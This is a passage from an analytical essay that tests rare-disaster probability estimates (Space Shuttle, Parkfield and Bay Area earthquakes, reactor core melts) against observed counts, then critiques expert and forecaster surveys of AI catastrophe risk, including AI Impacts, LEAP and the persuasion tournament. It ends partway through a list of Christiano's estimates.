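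Short-range track records are therefore a good reason to prefer one forecaster's judgement to another's, but a much weaker reason to treat a probability for 2050 as a frequency.

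## Hazard estimates later compared with counts

Some estimates of rare disasters are decades old and can now be compared with what happened, which is not yet possible for a forecast for 2050. Engineers estimated how often NASA would lose a Space Shuttle, seismologists estimated how soon an earthquake would strike, and a US government study estimated how often a reactor core would melt. Even over decades, only a few such events occur, which is enough to show that an estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand but seldom enough to show that it is wrong by a factor of two.

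### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew on a flight in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. It was an appendix to the official report on the shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

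The higher estimates were based on a count. NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had reviewed the record of solid-fuel rockets, the type that lifted the shuttle off the pad, and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Some of the failures happened on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two of these rockets, so a rate of 1 in 100 per rocket would mean about 1 in 50 per flight.

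NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Objecting to the comparison with uncrewed rockets was reasonable, since crewed vehicles do get more careful inspection. But the officials defended their number with the history of crewed flight, which was much too short to support it. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight has a 79 percent chance of surviving that many flights, and at a 1 in 10 risk the chance is still 8 percent.

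Engineers also disagreed with one another. Feynman reports that, for the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. He made his own rough estimate from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission took about 500 seconds of engine time, so his guess implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

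The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles, Challenger and Columbia. The loss rate was 1.5 percent, or about 1 in 68 flights, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.2 percent. The table shows how well various constant per-flight risks fit the record.

| Risk per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or fewer |
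|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in a million | almost 100% |
| 1 in 500 | 3% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 85% |
| 1 in 30 | 94% | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | about 1 in 12,000 |

The managers' figure has been untenable since the Challenger accident. The chance of a loss within 25 flights is 1 in 4,000 if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is right, and 22 percent if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 is right. Someone who had thought the managers a hundred times more likely to be right than the engineers should have favoured the engineers by about nine to one after that single accident. The full record fits the engineers' figure, but it also fits 1 in 30 tolerably well, so it doesn't show that the engineers were accurate.

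### Early flights and late flights

A single frequency for all 135 flights describes the risk of each flight only if that risk stayed the same. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and thirty years of flight experience to estimate in hindsight the risk of earlier flights. According to a newspaper summary posted by Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, NASA's analysis put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next sixteen and 1 in 90 by 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. By either estimate, the average of 1 in 68 greatly understates the risk of the first flights and somewhat overstates the risk of the last.

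Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped in steps as engineers fixed problems revealed by accidents. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40 percent. They also report that a later change in how NASA applied foam to the fuel tank raised the risk by about 80 percent, because more debris of the kind that destroyed Columbia in 2003 struck the vehicle.

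Two accidents alone are too few to show that the early flights were more dangerous. One loss came in the first 25 flights and one in the remaining 110. If all 135 flights had been equally risky, the chance that at least one of the two losses fell in the first 25 would be 34 percent. The steep decline in estimated risk comes from a model whose builders knew about both accidents, so the accidents can't independently test it. The early record is compatible with the model. Risks of 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10 imply 2.6 expected losses in 25 flights, with a 25 percent chance of one or none.

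Benjamin and colleagues tried to estimate what a risk analysis would have found without hindsight. For the dangers that the accidents had revealed, they used the values an analyst would have assumed without knowing of the accidents. By their estimate, the real risk just before Challenger was about 1 in 10, five times the 1 in 50 that a detailed analysis would have given at the time. Actual predictions varied much more. One early analysis gave 1 in 35, another gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a limited analysis in 1998 gave 1 in 234.

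Uncrewed launches provide better evidence that new rockets are dangerous, because they fail often enough to count. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or 9 percent. In the rocket families they examined, the chance of loss typically halved after about 40 flights. They fit the same smooth curve to the shuttle, whereas Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell in steps. The shuttle's two losses are too few to show which shape is right.

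A count of losses also leaves out flights that were nearly lost. Big Think describes a near-disaster on the second mission after Challenger and raises the question of whether the long run of safe flights that followed was due to skill or luck. Between the loss of Challenger and the loss of Columbia on the shuttle's 113th flight, 87 flights in a row returned safely. A vehicle with a constant 1 in 50 risk of loss per flight has a 17 percent chance of such a run, so luck is a serious possibility. Feynman had made a similar point about the rubber seals that failed on Challenger, comparing officials' reasoning to taking reassurance from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights, and officials were reassured because those flights returned safely.

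### Parkfield

Earthquakes at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas Fault, seemed regular enough to forecast from their dates alone. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* lists moderate earthquakes there in 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, and two earlier ones, in 1857 and 1881, that newspapers had suggested. They came about 22 years apart, except that the 1934 earthquake was ten years early. In 1985 the US Geological Survey forecast a probability of about 95 percent that the next one would strike by 1993. It struck in September 2004, 38 years after the 1966 earthquake.

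The forecast depended heavily on how the 1934 earthquake was treated. The five gaps between the earthquakes are 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with an average of 21.8 and a standard deviation of 7.2. If the 1934 earthquake had instead happened in 1944, as a regular pattern would predict, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be only 1.5. A third approach is to assume that earthquakes strike at random, at a constant rate of one every 21.8 years. For a forecast made in 1985, with no earthquake since 1966, these three approaches give very different probabilities.

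| Assumption | Earthquake by 1993 | Still none by 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at a constant rate | 31% | 42% |
| Bell curve, all gaps as recorded | 64% | 2% |
| Bell curve, with 1934 moved to 1944 | over 99.9% | practically zero |

No reading of the full record in the table gives a probability close to 95 percent. To reach that figure, forecasters had to treat the 1934 earthquake largely as an exception to a rule they had inferred from only six dates. That judgement affected the estimate far more than any of the arithmetic.

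The calculations behind an estimate can also contain errors. Besides the long-range forecast, the Survey published probabilities that a small tremor at Parkfield would turn out to be the foreshock of a larger one. Eight years later, Lindh and Lim (1995) reported in *A Clarification, Correction, and Updating of Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Scenarios* that these calculations contained two small algebraic errors.

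One missed deadline is strong evidence, though not proof, that 95 percent was too high. The quiet years to 1993 had a 69 percent chance under the constant-rate assumption and a 5 percent chance under the forecast, so they favoured the constant rate by about 14 to 1. They are much weaker evidence for the constant rate over the bell curve that uses all the gaps, under which those years had a 36 percent chance. The forecasters were right about the earthquake's place and approximate size, which a score based only on the date leaves out.

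### The San Francisco Bay Area

In 1999 the US Geological Survey put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the San Francisco Bay Area before 2030 at 0.7 ± 0.1. The Survey had to calculate this number from a model rather than measure it, because the region has had very few earthquakes of that size since written records began.

Geologists divided the main faults into segments and estimated how fast each segment slips and which ones might break together. Where the evidence allowed several answers, experts gave each a weight. The team used Monte Carlo simulation to draw many random combinations of these inputs and kept those in which the total slip was consistent with the measured motion of the tectonic plates. They used these combinations to calculate how often each fault should produce a large earthquake in the long run, then converted the rates into thirty-year probabilities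 using assumptions about how the chance of a rupture changes with the time since the last one.

A region with many faults can have a high overall chance of a large earthquake even when no single fault is very likely to rupture. The Survey's next forecast, described in *Summary of Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region* by the Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities, covered seven main fault systems and a "background" of unstudied faults. If eight sources were independent and each had a 14 percent chance of producing a large earthquake, the chance of at least one large earthquake would be 1 − 0.86⁸, or 70 percent.

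The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark challenged the 1999 figure in a 2003 paper. *What is the chance of an earthquake* (2018), a reading group's blog post named after the paper, identifies the figure's meaning as the paper's central question. Freedman and Stark considered each of the usual interpretations of probability. A frequency needs a series of cases, but the years from 2000 to 2030 happen only once. Anyone who imagines repeating them has to say what stays the same and what varies. If the stresses in the rock are the same every time, the earthquake might occur in every repetition or in none.

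Treating the probability as a degree of belief avoids this problem, but a belief has to belong to someone. The figure combined data, physical assumptions and the opinions of many experts, and it isn't obvious that any of them held the resulting belief. Freedman and Stark concluded that the probability was a property of the Survey's model and describes the Earth only if the model does. Nobody had tested the model on the kind of event it was forecasting. They also objected that the ± 0.1 left out major sources of error. It reflected variation within the model, so a mistake in an assumption shared by all the simulations wouldn't widen it. They advised residents to secure their homes, store supplies and largely ignore the number.

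The argument against the frequency reading is convincing. If 0.7 is instead an average over models, it can still serve as a degree of belief, and the ± 0.1 makes no difference to a bet on a single thirty-year window. But a reader has good reason to adopt that degree of belief only if the people who chose the inputs and weights judged well.

Defenders of such forecasts see no alternative to probabilities. USGS's *The nature of earthquake prediction* (2003) calls earthquake prediction "inherently statistical" and describes the demand for an exact time, place and magnitude as unrealistic. On this view, scientists start with a broad window and narrow it as their data and understanding improve. The Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities' *The Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, Version 2* (2008) argues that California needs a credible assessment of the hazard to set building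 codes and insure homes. It describes the starting point of such an assessment as "a model of probabilities", a point on which the forecasters and Freedman and Stark agree.

The two sides differ over whether an untested model is good enough to act on. Marzocchi and Zechar (2011), in *Earthquake Forecasting and Earthquake Prediction*, complain that seismologists have written much about technical methods for choosing the best forecasting model but very little about the practical and philosophical side of that choice. An international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, now tests models on earthquakes that haven't happened yet, under rules fixed in advance, and has had more than 400 models and model versions under evaluation. These tests answer part of the objection, but they work best for small and moderate earthquakes, which are common. Someone still has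 to judge whether a model that does well on those can be trusted for a large one.

Later official figures changed without any large earthquake in the region. The Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities gave 62 percent for 2003 to 2032 and attributed the change to new data and methods. The windows for the 70 and 62 percent estimates share 27 years, so most of the fall must reflect a change in the model rather than in the faults. The current official figure is 72 percent for 2014 to 2043.

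Experience so far does little to test any of these numbers. By the end of 2024, no earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more had struck the Bay Area since the 1999 forecast. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of 25 years without such an earthquake is 47 percent when the thirty-year probability is 60 percent, and 26 percent when it is 80 percent. The record therefore favours the lower end of the Survey's range over the upper end by less than two to one. Even in 2030, the only outcome to compare with the forecast will be whether at least one such earthquake occurred.

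### Reactors: the calculation and its error bars

Nuclear reactors together run for thousands of reactor-years, which gives a better chance of checking a small probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was a pioneering attempt to calculate the full risk. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. His team acknowledged that it had estimated the risks rather than measured them, because the 50 or so commercial plants in the United States had never had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity.

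The Reactor Safety Study worried some officials from the start. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Hanauer, who supported the project, wondered whether anyone should "undertake such a study till we really know how". Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent.

The team broke each possible accident into steps, such as a burst pipe followed by the failure of a pump and then of its backup. It estimated the probability of each step from failure records, or from engineers' judgement where there were no records, and combined the probabilities to get a chance of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year that the core would melt. The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which makes the range 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

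In 1977 the commission asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised its method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), but could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain, however, that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds, and thought a factor of five was too small. Lewis repeated this on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) and said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

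An example of what troubled them is the study's estimate of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, the chance is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The study treated these as the lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

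Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and there was no reason to put the answer midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same bounds gives about one in two million, 500 times the procedure's result. For a better estimate, they used the one recorded failure, which operators of a US-designed reactor in Germany had found when they tested its emergency shutdown system. One failure in 659 reactor-years, with monthly tests, meant that the system would be out of order about 6 times in 100,000 when operators needed it, four to five times the study's estimate.

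They considered subjective probabilities necessary and appropriate, provided that the study labelled them clearly and stated their limits. They pointed out that betting odds on horses, which are also opinions, match race results remarkably well over the long run. They worried most about steps that nobody had experience of, such as the rupture of the reactor vessel. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred, without adding uncertainty for the differences between them.

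Error bounds that are too narrow can make the risk itself look too small. The study's 1 in 20,000 was a median, and it described its uncertainty with lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. If the factor of five marks the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is about 1 in 12,000. If the median is right but the factor should have been twenty, the mean rises to about 1 in 3,800, because the rates in the upper tail are so much higher. The mean gives the probability of a melt in one reactor next year, so widening the range raises that probability even when the median stays the same.

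In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the numerical estimate of overall accident risk reliable, as its chairman told Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

The nuclear industry defended the study's central estimate more than its error bounds. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the mean was most likely 12 times too high and that, if it was too low, the factor was less than four. But it found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. Both reviews therefore found that the study overstated its precision, although they disagreed about the direction of the error.

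### Which accidents and which reactors?

Lewis and colleagues cite about 300 reactor-years of experience with the world's largest commercial reactors and 2,000 with naval reactors, all without a core melt, but they call the naval experience "of questionable applicability". If no core melt has occurred in n reactor-years, the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly rate per reactor is about 3/n. That limit is 1 in 100 for the commercial reactors alone and 1 in 770 with the naval reactors included. Neither limit is low enough to confirm or refute the *WASH-1400* estimate of 1 in 20,000, but including the naval reactors would have made the evidence for safety look almost eight times as strong. In 1981 *Nuclear Technology* published a defence of *WASH-1400* that used separate counts for US commercial reactors, commercial reactors worldwide, and commercial reactors worldwide plus those of the US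 Navy.

Benjamin and colleagues counted again after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. They counted three accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. This is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate the study predicted. The predicted rate implied 0.75 accidents over that period and a 4 percent chance of three or more.

Other choices are just as easy to defend. The 1975 study covered only American light-water reactors, so a count limited to those would exclude Chernobyl because of its design and Fukushima because of its location. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors rather than accidents gives five cases instead of three. Fuel also partly melted in less famous accidents at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The table gives the rate for each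 choice, with 95 percent confidence intervals that assume independent events and a constant rate. The US total is approximate.

| What to count | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core-melt accidents, US only | 1 | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 720 |
| Core-melt accidents, worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
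| Melted reactors, worldwide | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 1,300 |
| Accidents, with the three partial melts | 6 | 15,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 1,100 |

The study's 1 in 20,000 lies inside the first two intervals and outside the last two. The third row is a misleading test because one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors. Five independent melts would have had a probability of about 0.1 percent at the predicted rate. Counting the tsunami as one accident raises this to the 4 percent for three accidents. The fourth row is also a weak test, because a partial melt in one fuel channel is a much smaller event than the accidents the study was meant to predict.

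Benjamin and colleagues also sort the accidents by cause, and argue that only Fukushima came from a type of risk that analysts already knew. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, which the 1975 study hadn't considered, and at Chernobyl, operators took actions that no analysis of the time covered. Removing those two accidents leaves a rate of 1 in 15,000 from known risks, close to the prediction. This fairly identifies what the study got right, but it doesn't vindicate the prediction, because people took it as the chance that a core would melt for any reason, and because analysts had to decide after the fact which accidents counted as unforeseen. Benjamin and colleagues note that some people would also put Fukushima among the underappreciated risks, which would leave no accidents from known risks.

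The measured rate also depends on when counting starts and stops. Benjamin and colleagues note that the first two accidents came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, and suggest that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the prediction. But a count that ends just after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate. If the second accident decides when counting stops, an unbiased estimate uses one accident instead of two, which gives 1 in 4,000. By the mid-2020s, the world total had passed 20,000 reactor-years without another core melt, which lowers the rate to nearly 1 in 7,000 and raises the chance of three or more accidents at the predicted rate from 4 to 8 percent.

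Reactors have also changed, partly because of the accidents. A later study of five American plants by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found types of failure that its predecessor had recognised less well, such as leaking seals on the coolant pumps, and new ways to recover before the core is damaged. An old accident may therefore overstate the danger of a modern plant that has fixed its cause, while a modern calculation may understate the danger by omitting failures nobody has discovered yet. For the latter reason, the study advises caution about any calculated rate below 1 in 100,000 per year. Showing by counting alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is that low would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 750 years with 400 reactors running.

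## Surveys of experts on AI catastrophe

Nearly every published probability of an AI system killing a tenth of humanity comes from asking people what they think, because no such event has happened. Engineers estimating the risk of a reactor meltdown, by contrast, can count the few that have occurred.

A survey of experts measures how their opinions vary. Its sampling error is the difference, due to chance, between the average answer of those who replied and the average answer of the whole group they represent. This error shrinks as more people reply and would be zero if the entire profession did, but the profession's estimate of the event's probability could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

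### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the last two surveys. The 2022 survey had 738 participants who had recently published at one of two leading conferences. The October 2023 survey added four more venues and had 2,778 participants. Almost all the 2023 questions repeated those of earlier rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so answers from different years are fairly comparable.

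A 2023 survey question asked researchers how likely progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 respondents. The question had no deadline, so one respondent could have been thinking of the next thirty years and another of the next thousand.

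The mean (16 percent) is far above the median (5 percent) because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Half of the respondents said 5 percent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent, and neither the median nor the mean represents a view that the field shares.

The sampling error is small. For answers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 16.2, the standard deviation cannot exceed 36.8 points. With 1,321 answers, the 95 percent margin is therefore at most 2 points either way, and the mean answer among researchers like these was very probably between 14 and 18 percent. This range describes uncertainty about the mean answer, not the chance of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues make a similar distinction beside a chart of when researchers expect human-level AI, explaining that the 2023 confidence interval is narrower than the 2022 one because more people answered,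 and that the predictions had not converged.

The margin also depends on the assumption that the people who replied think like those who didn't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but worried researchers within each group may still have been more likely to answer.

The wording of the question affected the answers more than sampling did. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The wording that produced the 51 percent figure therefore had a median of at least 10 percent, double the median for the wording above.

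Questions about dates were even more sensitive to how they were worded. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents were given probabilities and named the year in which each would apply, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance of such machines in 17 years. The other half were given years and estimated a probability for each, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance in 34 years. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50 percent date moved from 2047 to 2116. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap, although only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption.

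In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a newer survey, from December 2024. It is probably the AI Impacts edition published in September 2026, in which case the responses were almost two years old when they appeared. A quarter of respondents put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, the median was 10 percent, and a quarter said 25 percent or more. The median had apparently doubled since 2023, but a change in wording could account for the whole increase.

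The choice of respondents can matter even more. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to people at a Harvard book talk, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. These people had chosen to attend, and the question told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the topic raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

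*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' answers averaged about 10 percent. Adding another thousand models would make that average more stable, but the answers are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the human surveys.

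### A tournament in persuasion

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had little incentive to work hard on their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to give participants a stronger incentive in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters from earlier tournaments spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money by persuading one another.

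The two groups remained far apart on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, give the quartiles in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024):

| Group | Lowest quarter, up to | Median | Highest quarter, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

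The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The estimate at the experts' 75th percentile is at least 100 times the estimate at the superforecasters' 25th. Few people changed their minds over months of argument, even among the most active, which suggests that the groups didn't disagree mainly because they knew different facts. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

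Since nobody can collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, an honest and careful estimate also best predicts what other careful people will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this works where evidence is scarce. If the tournament were repeated, forecasters could easily use the published medians to predict one another's answers, and their estimates might cluster around those medians without becoming more accurate.

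Even within one group, estimates vary with the definition of disaster. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the lower set of estimates was 0.38 percent for extinction this century and 2.1 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population. The article also mentions nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by the later date of 2200.

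### Two panels and smaller disasters

Newer surveys cover harms short of extinction, some over only the next few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk for the five years to late 2030. The most severe of five levels, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy.

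Assuming organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent. Assuming practical protections are in place, the average was still above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

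The confidence interval is again for the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues state in a note that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The experts saw one another's answers, so some of their agreement may come from the procedure.

Saeri and colleagues do not combine the 24 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, and the risks are far from independent. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or 89 percent, without new protections, and at least 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent, with them. If all the categories described the same few disasters, the overall chance without new protections could be as low as the largest single figure.

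The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. In wave 9, from May and June 2026, participants estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about such an event, though in 2022 they had been far less pessimistic about extinction.

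Both expert groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16 percent by 2031 for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5 percent chance to harm from a single category of risk, over a slightly shorter period and with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. A million deaths can't be more likely than 50, so the two panels seem to contradict each other.

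Several differences could explain the gap. Damage of $100 billion can meet either threshold, but the Delphi scale also includes intangible harm and does not seem to require a single event. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the LEAP figures are medians, and in the 2023 survey the mean was three times the median. The respondents also differ, and it is unclear how much of the gap is real disagreement about AI.

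LEAP also asked experts about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The question described a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Under slow progress, the median estimates were 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Under rapid progress, they were 1, 5 and 10 percent for the same years.

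| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Development largely unimpeded | Median about 50% before, 70% after |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | Median 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
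| Delphi study, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or similar | Late 2030 | No new protections | Mean 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
| LEAP, 2026 | An event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | None | Median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | Median 2% or 10% (experts) |

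Getting one number from the last row requires a probability of rapid progress. An earlier LEAP report gave a figure of 23 percent, which, as a commenter explains under *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was the experts' average estimate of the share of the panel that would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. The report's wording made this seem like the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it in November 2025. The two can differ widely. If every expert were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the probability that most of the panel chooses it would be zero.

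The medians also don't show how widely the panel disagreed. LEAP asked for the chance that by 2040 AI solves one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts said about 81 percent and another quarter said about 30 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### Forecasts of AI progress that came due

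None of the deadlines for catastrophe in the table has passed, but some forecasts of AI progress can be checked. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, over a decade earlier than forecasters on the website Metaculus had predicted in 2021. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament had also given AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent, according to the organisers' 2025 follow-up.

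By the method used earlier for the Space Shuttle, this result favours the experts over the superforecasters by nearly four to one. But it is only one question, and both groups thought the result very unlikely.

Grace and colleagues repeated 18 questions from 2016 about when AI would manage particular tasks, and the dates researchers predicted had moved later for 15 of them. These revisions don't compare forecasts with outcomes, but they show that the experts didn't always underestimate the speed of progress. Their general forecast was also unstable. The date by which they saw a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

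Faster progress than expected is a reason to raise an estimate of catastrophe, but perhaps by less than one might think. Suppose a forecaster accepts LEAP's median figures for 2100, 10 percent under rapid progress and 2 percent under slow progress, and treats these as the only two scenarios. If she gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, her estimate of catastrophe is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. If recent results persuade her to raise that chance to 60 percent, her estimate rises to 6.8 percent. The mathematics contest changed her opinion about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it is almost no evidence about whether such AI would kill people, and most of the disagreement about extinction is about that question.

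Smaller disasters might provide a better test. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI programs estimate the chance of AI disasters. These range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The programs give the largest disasters a chance of less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Harford thinks we might well learn something about the larger risks from the smaller losses, which people can observe.

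Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from physics how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Nobody knows of a similar relationship for AI. The LEAP forecasters mostly expected a 50-death event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Counting such accidents would help predict the next one, but would be much less useful for estimating the risk of AI systems deliberately taking power, which could have quite different causes.

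### Four numbers from two people

When one person gives several numbers, readers can easily mix up the questions behind them. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI systems act as people intend, published a set of estimates because people kept asking him for the probability of a very bad outcome:

- 22 percent that AI takes over;
- 20 percent that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete;
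- 46 percent that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within those same ten years.

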